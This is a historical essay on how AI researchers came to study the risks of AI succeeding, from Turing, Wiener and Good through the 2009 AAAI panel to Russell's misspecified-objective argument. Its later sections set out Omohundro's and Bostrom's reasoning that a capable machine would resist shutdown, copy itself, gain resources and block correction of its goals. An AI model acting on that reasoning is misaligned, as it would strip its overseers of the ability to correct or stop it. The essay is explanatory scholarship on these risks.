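# How AI researchers came to worry about the consequences of success, and why attention shifted around 2013

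## The question of what happens if AI research succeeds

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science in which researchers try to build machines that can do what people do with their minds. It became a field in the summer of 1956, when John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester organised a research programme at Dartmouth College. They proposed to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could solve at the time, and improve themselves. A year later Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two other early researchers, predicted that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future".

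AI researchers wrote very little about what would happen if they succeeded. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell traces his interest in this gap to David Lodge's novel *Small World*. In the novel, a young literary theorist asks a panel of eminent critics what would follow if everyone agreed with them. The question causes consternation because the critics have been focused on winning the argument. Russell thought one could ask the leading figures in AI much the same question: "What if you succeed?" He and Peter Norvig devoted the final section of their AI textbook, first published in 1995, to the question. They allowed for good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusion. By the third edition, in 2010, many people had begun to worry about superhuman AI, but Russell recalls that they were mostly outsiders to the field.

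Russell later campaigned on the issue, so he is not a neutral source. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a similar account in *The Singularity* (2010), before the campaign began. He thought the prospect of machines more intelligent than people should fascinate AI researchers, philosophers and cognitive scientists, but found that it mostly did not. The discussion took place in internet forums, in popular books and at workshops organised by the Singularity Institute, a small independent body. Chalmers listed the academic exceptions in one footnote: some writings by Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Douglas Hofstadter and Hans Moravec, two symposia that Hofstadter organised in 1999 and 2000, and some activities at an Oxford institute. Chalmers was not neutral either, since an invitation to a "Singularity Summit" had prompted him to write, but his list is short enough to check easily.

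### The terms

*Success* in AI means building machines that match or exceed people across most tasks. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and perform most intellectual tasks that people can. A chess program is not AGI because it cannot draft a contract. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) warns against measuring progress on a single scale of intelligence. A search engine, for example, has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program. He therefore doesn't expect machines to overtake people at a single moment. By the time a system is competent at everything, it will almost certainly be far better than people at many things.

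*Superintelligence* is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Chalmers suggests the standard of a system at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. An *intelligence explosion* is the hypothesis that machines able to improve AI would make themselves more capable at an accelerating rate. Chalmers distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", in which machines design ever faster processors. By his definition, a machine that thinks the same thoughts in half the time has not become more intelligent. Writers on the subject use "the singularity" loosely for either explosion, and sometimes for rapid technical change in general.

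People give a machine a *misspecified objective* when the goal leaves out or misstates something they care about. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, gives the example of a system that ends world hunger by killing people when they become hungry. *Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want it to pursue. Burden counts a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, whether a person, an institution or humanity as a whole, so a system could be perfectly aligned with a dictator.

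*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A program that had copied itself onto computers its owner could not reach would be a small-scale example. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects, so a worldwide tyranny that could never end would count even if everyone survived it.

*Deep learning* is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, which are programs that adjust many internal numbers until they give the right answers on a set of examples. Most AI progress since 2012 has come from it. *AI safety*, a research field that took its name in the mid-2010s, studies how to prevent accidents and loss of control in AI systems. A researcher in this field might ask whether a very capable system would let its operators switch it off. *AI ethics* is the research field concerned mainly with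 present harms such as bias, surveillance and unfair treatment, including whether a bank's software turns down one ethnic group more often than another.

### Working too well at the wrong thing

The worry about success concerns a machine that is extremely good at its task when the task is not quite what people wanted. In his lecture slides *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, Russell describes the trouble with better AI as a system "incredibly good at achieving something other than" what we really want. People also worry about AI for other reasons. A machine may fail, as when a driverless car does not detect a pedestrian. A criminal may misuse a machine that works well. A system already in use may treat people unfairly because it learned from unfair records.

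Greater ability makes a machine with a misspecified objective more dangerous, because it can find more ways of reaching the objective, including ways that nobody thought to forbid. Better engineering does reduce the risk of failure, as when sharper vision makes a driverless car safer, so anyone who thinks of AI risk as a collection of malfunctions will reasonably expect progress to cure it. Russell also argues that the machine needs only competent decision-making and an internet connection to be dangerous, not the spontaneous malevolence or robot army seen in films.

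Russell treats misuse, where the machine's goals match those of some "nefarious subgroup", as a separate problem, and notes that synthetic biology and nuclear fission raise the same issue. In *If We Succeed* he lists cybercrime, surveillance, disinformation, bias, inequality, autonomous weapons and the displacement of people from their jobs, says that other contributors to the same volume handle them well, and then turns to what he calls his own concern, the consequences of creating general-purpose AI. He is blunter in the slides, where he answers the charge that he and others like him are Luddites by writing, "It isn't 'Ethics of AI', it's common sense!" His point was that keeping AI beneficial should be an ordinary part of building it, as containment is part of fusion research, but a researcher who had spent years on bias or surveillance might easily take the remark as dismissing that work.

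The boundary is not clean, though, and one of Russell's examples falls on both sides of it. To maximise clicks, social media companies use algorithms that choose what each user sees. According to Russell, these algorithms learn what people like and also learn to change people, because changing a user's mind is another way to get more clicks. He blames this process for the resurgence of fascism, among other things, which is far more contestable than the mechanism itself. But if he is right about the mechanism, programs that are not very clever are already causing harm by succeeding at the wrong thing.

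Success could also go badly without any misspecified objective. Russell imagines a villain who strips the safeguards from a powerful system. He also imagines humanity slowly growing feeble because machines manage everything for it, as in E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. Loss of control is the most debated consequence of success, but showing that it is unlikely would not answer the worry about enfeeblement.

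### Turing, Wiener and Good

Writers of fiction and satire had the thought well before computer scientists did. The online *Timeline of AI safety* has Samuel Butler suggesting in 1863 that machines might supplant people as the dominant form of life, and a robot rebellion that ends in human extinction in the 1920 play *R.U.R.*

Alan Turing, the mathematician often regarded as the founder of computer science, took the idea seriously in 1951, when he told a learned society in Manchester that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers" and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another warning Turing gave that year. If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept the machines subservient, perhaps by cutting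 the power at strategic moments, Turing thought the species would feel greatly humbled. Russell believes that Turing had in mind machines pursuing fixed objectives at odds with human benefit. That reading is generous, since Turing goes straight from superior ability to control in these passages and does not mention objectives.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did write about objectives. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and in December 1959 he lectured on its social consequences at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. *Science* published the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it, he argued against the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what its makers put in. His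 evidence was a checkers program that reviewed its past games and adjusted the weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of this practice, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

Wiener argued that speed alone could make a machine dangerous, even if it was no more intelligent than people. People might be able to understand its behaviour in principle, but only understand it too late. He imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximise output, where unsold bottles bankrupt the owner before he realises that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also considered a machine built to direct a nuclear war. Its makers would have to train it on war games, because they couldn't train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may secure "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of the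 nation's survival. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire.

Wiener also saw a problem that wording the purpose carefully would not solve. People want a slave to be intelligent so that he is useful, but they also want him to be subservient. Wiener thought complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level of reasoning for a long time, though that level would rise steadily.

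The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, added the idea of acceleration. In a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. His better-known 1965 paper grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to the note that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces.

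Good's paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, favors building such a machine. It begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Good defines this as a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and human intelligence would be left far behind. The first one would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good adds, "It is curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction." Chalmers, and Russell in his slides, both quote the sentence about the last invention but stop just before the proviso, which is the part about danger.

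Chalmers reports that Good's article went largely unappreciated at the time, although Good was an eminent academic. Wiener had published in one of the most prominent journals in science. AI researchers of the 1960s could have found the argument fairly easily.

### What "neglected" can mean

A question is *neglected* if it receives little research, money or professional attention relative to its possible importance. People who disagree about a question's importance can therefore disagree about whether it is neglected. Chalmers argued that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion would justify thinking about what form it might take and how to influence the outcome, whereas someone who puts the chance at zero would consider a handful of papers enough.

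The attention itself is easier to measure, by how many people worked on the question, who they were and how the work was funded. Of the four academics in Chalmers's footnote, Bostrom is a philosopher and Hanson an economist, so even this short list overstates the interest among people who built AI systems. The *Timeline of AI safety* names two technology investors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, as key funders of the organisations that worked on the question between 2000 and 2012. Relying so heavily on a few private donors made the funding insecure, whatever the amount.

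A question can also be neglected by being left out of a field's textbooks and conferences, but this one was never entirely absent from them. Russell and Norvig's textbook, which more than 1,300 universities have used, had a section on what happens if AI succeeds from 1995. It was only a closing section and reached no conclusion, but a student who read to the end would have come across the question. In 2008 the main association of AI researchers convened a panel on long-term futures, and its chairs, Horvitz and Selman, issued an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009).

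Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* brought the idea to a wide public in 2005, but five years later Chalmers found that academics were still avoiding it despite the popular attention.

The main dates are these:

- 1965: I. J. Good describes an intelligence explosion.
- 1995: Russell and Norvig publish the first edition of their textbook.
- 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.
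- 2005: Nick Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
- 2009: The panel on long-term AI futures issues its interim report.
- 2012: Deep learning takes off.
- 2013: Russell gives his first public talk on superintelligent AI.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- 2015: AI researchers and others sign an open letter on artificial intelligence.
- 2016: The paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appears.
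- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 2023: Governments sign the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit.

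## Why AI researchers left the question unstudied

Russell and Norvig called the closing section of their 1995 textbook "What If We Do Succeed?", but they had little to put in it. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), Russell remembers the picture in 1994 as fairly balanced. The benefits could be enormous, but success might also bring mass unemployment, and anyone who builds a system smarter than himself obviously has a problem of control. Russell illustrates this problem with a gorilla who wonders whether its ancestors should have produced humans. By his own account, though, he did not yet understand well why people would fail to control such a system. The analogy doesn't help much to explain this, because gorillas never designed humans. In 1960 Wiener had described one way it could happen, in which a machine pursues a purpose its owner did not quite mean, but Russell had apparently not made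 the connection.

A few years later Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away with the impression that most people in the field were not interested in the long-term effects of major advances. *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) contains this account, in notes by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was investigating the social implications of AI. Russell said his colleagues had not studied the question because it looked unserious, they took talk of risk as an attack on their field, they had more immediate problems to work on, and nobody had a technical framework for studying it. He considered the missing framework the key obstacle. Russell had made up his mind about the risks by then, and people rarely explain their opponents' inaction generously, so each of these causes needs other evidence.

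### Two booms and two busts

AI had twice disappointed people who expected a great deal of it. Russell dates the first collapse to the late 1960s, when early work on machine learning and machine translation fell short of expectations. In 1973, a report for the British government concluded that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". The second boom came in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and ended around 1990. In Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, a podcast interview, Russell recalls telling Wall Street people at a dinner in 1994 that he worked on AI. Someone interrupted him to say, "I thought AI failed in the 80s."

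After two such episodes, many researchers thought human-level AI was very far away. In 2009 Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI scientists openly called the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. As late as February 2014 Tom Mitchell, who chaired Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, thought that advanced AI would probably not be a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014).

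But remoteness cannot be the whole explanation. Simon and Newell did not think success was remote when they made their prediction in 1957, yet they and the other optimists of the 1950s and 1960s wrote almost nothing about its consequences. Remoteness is a much better explanation for why researchers neglected the question in the 1990s and 2000s.

### What paid

Researchers also had little to gain from studying the question. Tom Dietterich, a professor at Oregon State University, said in GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* that the agencies that fund AI research generally cared more about making systems more capable than about making them safe. He added that most mainstream researchers were building specific tools for specific applications. A researcher working on speech recognition, for example, has little reason to ask what a generally intelligent machine would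 do.

The lack of a framework made this worse. A doctoral student needs a problem on which a few years of work will produce a result that others can check, and "will we lose control?" was not such a problem. Russell told GiveWell that government science funders were unlikely to pay for work on AI risk until a framework existed. To create one, he proposed a retreat of one or two weeks for about a dozen researchers, followed by a few years of work before they had anything useful to publish. Someone would have had to support them during those years.

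Dietterich predicted that research grants would raise academics' interest in safety. When the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, offered grants in 2015, it received about 300 applications for a total of nearly $100 million, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). This supports the idea that a lack of funding was part of the reason researchers had neglected the subject. It is not a clean test, because the subject had become more respectable by 2015 and the call also covered labour economics, liability law and autonomous weapons.

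Some researchers did work on safe machines. In 1994, Dan Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington published a paper on safe software agents that took up Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. As Dietterich summarised the difficulty they found, a machine can't obey such a law until it has decided whether the law applies to a given action, including whether the action will contribute indirectly to someone's injury. He told GiveWell that the AI community regarded this as a legitimate object of study. Roboticists also took safety seriously, because their coding errors can make a heavy machine move erratically. So the field had no taboo on safety as such. But researchers interested in safe agents did not necessarily worry about superintelligence, and Etzioni later became one of the better-known critics of that worry.

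### Science fiction and the fear of alarm

Good had complained that hardly anyone outside science fiction discussed the control of very intelligent machines. Decades later, the subject's association with science fiction had become a reason for scientists to avoid it. Russell told GiveWell that the idea of advanced machines harming society had long belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the AI community, usually people without strong technical credentials. He had grown up on *Star Trek* and *2001*, but they did not lead him to treat the danger as a research problem, and he says in *Defining Intelligence* that he was a "pretty straightforward techno-optimist" in his youth.

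Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, provides better evidence because he began by assuming that the scientists had good reasons. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet more people who worked on AI. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he writes that his friends' colleagues seemed largely uninterested in the risks, or reluctant to discuss them "for fear of appearing unserious to others". His account is second-hand and gives no numbers, but it fits what Russell said.

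The remaining suspected cause is that a field which had lost funding before was afraid of frightening the public. Russell told GiveWell that experts sometimes saw claims of risk as an attack motivated by technophobia. In 2019 he wrote about an "instinct to circle the wagons" in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, though he was describing reactions from after 2013, when there was far more criticism to react to. The evidence for a link to lost funding is weaker. The British report of 1973 complained that AI had achieved too little, and the investors of the 1980s left for the same reason, not out of fear of AI. Researchers might reasonably have learned from these busts to avoid grand promises, and a warning about superintelligence implies a very grand one, that AI will work. That is a plausible motive for silence, but Russell, Mitchell and Dietterich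 did not mention it to GiveWell.

### The AAAI panel

AI researchers did examine the question at some length once before 2013. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a study of the long-term influence of AI on society. He thought the public mood had changed. "Something new has taken place in the past five to eight years," he told The New York Times, adding that technologists were "replacing religion". Horvitz ran the study with Selman. Its terms of reference cite Good's intelligence explosion and the writings of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author who had predicted a "singularity". The panel was to respond to concerns about loss of human control and to consider machines that might reach or surpass human abilities. The terms also mentioned possible policies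 to constrain autonomous systems.

The panel's 25 members included Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University, along with Mitchell, Dietterich, Etzioni, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. Russell, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were not members, so the panel did not include the people who had argued for the danger at greatest length.

The members divided into three subgroups. David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the one on the pace of progress, public concerns and control. Milind Tambe chaired the second, titled "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing" in the terms of reference. David Waltz chaired the third, on ethical and legal questions. After several months of email and telephone calls, members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

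Molecular biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Horvitz and Selman chose the place partly for that association and partly, they admitted, because it is a fabulous place for a meeting, but they limited the comparison. The biologists had faced an urgent problem and had met during a moratorium on their own research, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress".

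The chairs' interim report came out in August 2009. McAllester's subgroup had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, and the panel was sceptical overall of that idea, of a "coming singularity" and of large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. Horvitz and Selman attributed these ideas to futurists, popular novels, films and science fiction authors. They named Ray Kurzweil and Asimov but not Good, a statistician cited in the terms of reference.

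Members did agree that more research would be valuable on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", to minimise unexpected outcomes. Verifying a system means checking, ideally by proof, that it will stay within its specification. Some members also wanted better definitions of "intelligence explosion" and its possible forms. They expected technical work to clarify how likely each form was and what risks it carried.

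The same subgroup suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to shorter-term problems that someone could act on. This fits poorly with the call for research, because if researchers still had to define the intelligence explosion before they could estimate its likelihood, it was early to assure the public that the likelihood was low. The interim report also gives hardly any reasons for the scientists' comfort, apart from the remarks about slow progress.

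The other two subgroups were more concrete. By August the chairs were describing the second as a group on "shorter-term challenges", and their summary of its work did not estimate when any disruptive advance might arrive. The group recommended research on privacy, on passing tasks between people and machines, and on systems that can explain their reasoning. It also warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that studies its victims over a long period before acting. The third subgroup discussed who is liable when an autonomous system does something costly that nobody foresaw, and what happens to people who deal with machines that only appear to care about them. It wanted ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars to join the work.

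Newspaper readers got a rather different impression. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) appeared on 25 July, ten days after panel members gave a one-hour public briefing in Pasadena, listed in the conference programme as IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). The article opened with a robot that can recharge itself, unstoppable computer viruses and Predator drones. It described scientists "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI who were debating limits on research. Further down, it reported that the scientists generally discounted the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences.

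The members were also less united than the summary suggests. "The Singularity" (2009), a post on the computer science blog *Computational Complexity*, reports a conversation with McAllester, who chaired the subgroup that had advised reassurance. He would not commit to a date for machines out-thinking people, but he said it could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually.

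No final report seems to have followed. Dietterich told GiveWell that the meeting had been interesting "but did not produce many concrete results", and that these questions needed much more investigation. The call for verification research outlasted the reassurance. The research priorities attached to the 2015 open letter quoted that call, and Horvitz himself later started a hundred-year study of AI whose topics included loss of control.

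### The institutes outside the field

While the AAAI panel was meeting, two small organisations were already working on the question full time or nearly so. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford used mathematics, philosophy and science to study large questions about the future of civilisation, including threats to human survival. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute in California, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked on how to give a machine more intelligent than people goals that were good for them. GiveWell put the Oxford institute's 2013 budget at about £700,000, spread over all the risks it studied, and MIRI's 2014 revenue at $1,237,557. MIRI's research used formal logic and philosophy more than most machine learning did, so an AI researcher who read one of its papers would have found little that resembled his own work.

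AI researchers rarely wrote down why they ignored these groups. The fullest surviving list of reasons comes from Karnofsky, a sceptical prospective donor with no training in AI, who first heard about the Singularity Institute in 2007. According to Open Philanthropy, he accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible and that nothing guaranteed it would be friendly. His objections were to the institute itself. No impressive experts endorsed it, its staff seemed to him to resist any measurable test of their views, and they apparently thought they might build AGI themselves, well ahead of everyone else. Many supporters argued that the goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success justified a donation, though the institute itself rejected that argument. A wide range of people he spoke to found the whole thing "wacky".

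Karnofsky also objected to the argument itself. The institute seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an *agent*, a system that chooses actions and carries them out. He thought it might well be a *tool*, which works out an answer and leaves people to decide what to do with it, as a route planner does. None of the supporters he asked could explain to his satisfaction why agents were more likely. In 2012 he published his criticisms at length and guessed that the tool objection, or something like it, was why computer scientists had stayed away.

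Most items on this list concern the people who raised the problem, rather than the problem itself. An institute can overestimate its own abilities and still be right that a problem exists. But outsiders with limited time have to judge by credentials, and the Singularity Institute's were poor by academic standards. This also discouraged researchers with good credentials from taking up the subject, because they could see that nobody with good credentials worked on it.

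### The Open Philanthropy inquiry

Karnofsky could check his guess by asking the computer scientists. GiveWell's grant-making project, Open Philanthropy, began a short investigation in January 2014, which included the conversations with Mitchell, Russell and Dietterich. In June 2014 Karnofsky described two possible explanations for the field's inactivity. Either it came from "justified confidence that action is not needed now", or the field was failing to act when action might well have helped. He already leaned towards the second.

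By early 2015 Karnofsky no longer assumed that an important topic would have its experts, and that if they were silent they must have strong counterarguments. He now thought there were no such experts, because the risks did not belong to any particular branch of computer science or bear on any recognisable near-term problem. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when it appeared in 2014, but friends in the field told him that many of its points were new to their colleagues. He also noticed that the researchers who criticised the book did not use his tool objection. GiveWell's overview of August 2015 describes "fairly extensive attempts" to find sophisticated arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for. GiveWell's staff found the arguments largely unconvincing.

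This is the best evidence that researchers had mostly not considered the question, rather than considered and rejected it, but the overview cites notes from only three conversations with senior AI researchers, two of whom had served on the AAAI panel. Karnofsky had also been introduced to the subject by the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. He was growing closer to that community, and he acknowledges that this made him readier to trust its arguments.

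The two panel members did give reasons. Mitchell told GiveWell that researchers had few incentives to develop an AI that might threaten society, whereas criminals have every incentive to write viruses. Dietterich saw no evidence that a chain reaction of self-improvement was likely, and he noted that learning systems run out of memory. CALO, a large military-funded assistant program he had worked on in the 2000s, could run for only about a week before it filled its disks. These reasons have merit, but they don't address the whole worry. Mitchell's point about incentives applies to a dangerous machine that someone builds on purpose, and he allowed that in the very long run a threat could arise by accident. Dietterich's point applies to runaway growth in ability. In these notes, neither man discusses a very capable machine with a misspecified objective.

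### The panel on the evidence of 2009

The panel may have been right, given what anyone knew in February 2009. Deep learning had not yet had its breakthrough, and the most ambitious learning assistant the panel's members had built filled its disks in a week. Many popular predictions of a singularity rested on extrapolating the speed of computers. Russell also calls this method nonsense in the interview with Aventine, because a faster machine with the wrong program just gets "the wrong answer" sooner. He implicitly conceded part of the panel's case when he told GiveWell in 2014 that the rationale for delay was weaker than it had been five to ten years earlier. He was not fully convinced of the problem's importance himself until 2013.

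The panel's scepticism was reasonable as a forecast that nothing drastic would happen soon. McAllester's estimate of a couple of decades looks better in hindsight, which the panel did not have. However, Horvitz and Selman wrote of a low likelihood without giving any period, so their claim was not limited to the near future. Russell remembered the primary conclusion as being that the technology was too far off to be of present concern, which is a different claim and easier to defend.

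The evidence from 2009 gives less support to the advice to reassure outsiders. The panel had mainly examined an intelligence explosion and a robot uprising, the dangers that futurists and film-makers had made famous. Its interim report does not discuss Wiener's version, which requires neither and had been in print for almost fifty years. Expecting the danger to be far off was not a reason to ignore it either. Mitchell, who in 2014 still expected no significant trouble for 20 to 40 years, told GiveWell that it would make sense to think "at least a little bit" about it, and that there was little focused discussion at the time.

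## The argument that success could be harmful

The argument that persuaded Russell develops Wiener's warning about the purpose put into a machine. It runs like this:

1. Engineers build a machine to achieve an objective that they have stated.
2. The stated objective leaves out some things that people value.
3. A machine that is very good at optimising pushes the omitted things to extremes whenever this helps with the stated objective, even slightly.
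4. Almost any objective is easier to achieve for a machine that stays in operation and has plenty of resources, so a capable machine has a reason to resist correction.

Russell stated the point about omitted things in his field's mathematical terms. In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) worked out why a machine would try to keep running and gain resources. Bostrom (2012) restated this idea more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will*.

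### The things an objective leaves out

In *If We Succeed*, Russell describes a "standard model" of AI in which people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. A route planner looks for the sequence of roads that minimises a given quantity, such as driving time. A reinforcement learning system receives a numerical reward and learns by trial and error which behaviour maximises it. Control theorists, statisticians and economists work in much the same way, so AI researchers were following a respectable practice when they treated the objective as given.

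The habit does little harm in chess, where the rules state the whole objective. Outside such games, people can't list everything they care about. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) considered a system that optimises a function of n variables when the objective depends on only k of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care a great deal about one of those variables. For example, a program whose only objective is to minimise a building's heating bill will turn the heating off, even in January, because a lower bill always scores better, however cold the building gets.

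A small calculation makes the role of a machine's ability clearer. Suppose people have 100 units of land to divide between two uses, x and y, and they value a division at √x + √y, so each extra unit given to either use is worth a little less than the one before. The best division is 50/50. Engineers then build a machine and tell it only to maximise x. Its ability is the number of units it can shift from y to x.

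| Units the machine can shift | Division (x/y) | Worth to people | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50/50 | 14.14 | 0 |
| 10 | 60/40 | 14.07 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 70/30 | 13.84 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 90/10 | 12.65 | 1.49 |
| 50 | 100/0 | 10.00 | 4.14 |

The engineers make the same mistake in every row. If the machine can shift ten units, people lose half a per cent of what they had, which they might never notice. If it can shift all fifty, they lose 29 per cent. The loss also grows faster than the machine's ability. Going from ten units to twenty roughly quadruples it, and the very last unit adds 0.95 to the loss, about thirteen times as much as the first ten together. A unit added to x almost makes up for the unit taken from y when the division is nearly even, but makes up for much less of it when little y is left.

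This is why researchers came to worry about success itself. If engineers make the machine better at its job without correcting its objective, they make people worse off.

### What the numbers depend on

The calculation holds the total at 100, but a capable machine might also increase it. If the machine doubled the total to 200 and put everything into x, people would get √200, or 14.14, the same as from the best division of the original 100. If it more than doubled the total, they would be better off even though the machine had the wrong objective. Optimists about AI could fairly ask for this possibility to be counted, but it depends on adding the two terms, which lets enough x make up for having no y. If y were breathable air, multiplying √x by √y would be more realistic, and a division with no y would then be worth nothing however large x became.

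The starting point matters too. From 20/80, worth 13.42, a machine that maximises x and can shift ten units will reach 30/70, worth 13.84. People who tested it would conclude that maximising x was a good objective. A machine with the same objective that could shift eighty units would go to 100/0, worth only 10. So a misspecified objective can do well in trials with a weak machine and fail only when a stronger one pursues it.

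The damage also depends on the machine maximising x. If the engineers told it to raise x to 60 and then stop, it would do almost no damage, at least in this simple setting.

The most doubtful assumption is that nobody steps in. People who watched x climb from 50 to 60 to 70 would presumably switch the machine off long before it reached 100, but Omohundro gave a reason to think they might not be able to.

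### Staying in operation and gaining resources

Omohundro presented his paper at a conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008. Ron Arkin had ended an earlier talk there, on the ethics of military robots, by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. According to the text of his own talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro replied that even a chess robot could do harm. He argued that without special precautions it would resist being turned off, try to break into other computers to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

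A robot with the goal of playing good chess has a reason to stay on even if nobody gives it a survival instinct, because it can't play while it is off. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, because they would let it look further ahead. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) writes that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this reasoning. Omohundro had expected adults to agree and start designing safe systems, but some people in his audiences stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him.

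Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom thought the word misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people, for example, feel no urge to file their tax returns but do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. He used the term *instrumental* goals for those an agent pursues for the sake of something else, rather than for their own sake, as it does *final* goals.

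Bostrom divided the argument into two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so a superintelligence could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on a Philippine island. If the thesis is right, we can't rely on a machine clever enough to be dangerous to see that its objective is silly. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some intermediate goals are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These include self-preservation and *goal-content integrity*, which means keeping one's present final goals. Suppose the machine that maximises x learns that its engineers have noticed their mistake and intend to give it √x + √y instead. It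 can predict that the correction will lead to less x, which is bad by the only standard it has, so it has a reason to prevent the correction.

Bostrom hedged these claims more than many later retellings do. Self-preservation follows only if the goal extends some way into the future. Software that can copy itself has little need to protect any particular computer. An agent may have reasons to change its own final goals, for example to make a promise that others can believe. Orthogonality concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it can't be used to predict which machines engineers will build.

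A machine with a reason to resist being switched off may also not act on it. An ordinary chess program represents only the board and pieces, and none of its moves can affect the power supply, so it can't act on Omohundro's reasoning however well it plays. The argument applies to a machine that makes plans about the wider world and includes itself in them. This limit is close to Karnofsky's doubt about whether advanced AI would be an agent at all. Even a machine of this kind might lose a fight over the off switch, in which case it would do better to cooperate, but this reason to cooperate lasts only while the machine is too weak to win.

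The conclusion also depends on how the machine treats its objective. In *If We Succeed*, Russell describes later work on machines that are uncertain about what people want. If a person reaches for the off switch, such a machine can take this as evidence that it is doing something wrong, and under suitable assumptions it has no incentive to stop them. Self-protection therefore comes from pursuing a fixed objective with complete confidence, not from intelligence alone. Philosophical doubts remain about both theses. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) looked for weaknesses in them from four directions, including moral realism (the view that there are objective moral truths) and the messiness of human motivation. Human motivation seems the more awkward of these two for Bostrom, who grants that people, the most intelligent agents anyone has observed,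 often let their final goals drift without much concern.

### The case for starting early

Russell argues against putting the problem off until machines are more capable, without predicting that they soon will be. In his slides, he says that few AI researchers think superintelligence is imminent, but that breakthroughs are hard to predict and a solution would take a long time. Commercial and military momentum increases while researchers spend years developing concepts and professional standards, and governments need even longer to agree on regulation, if it turns out to be necessary.

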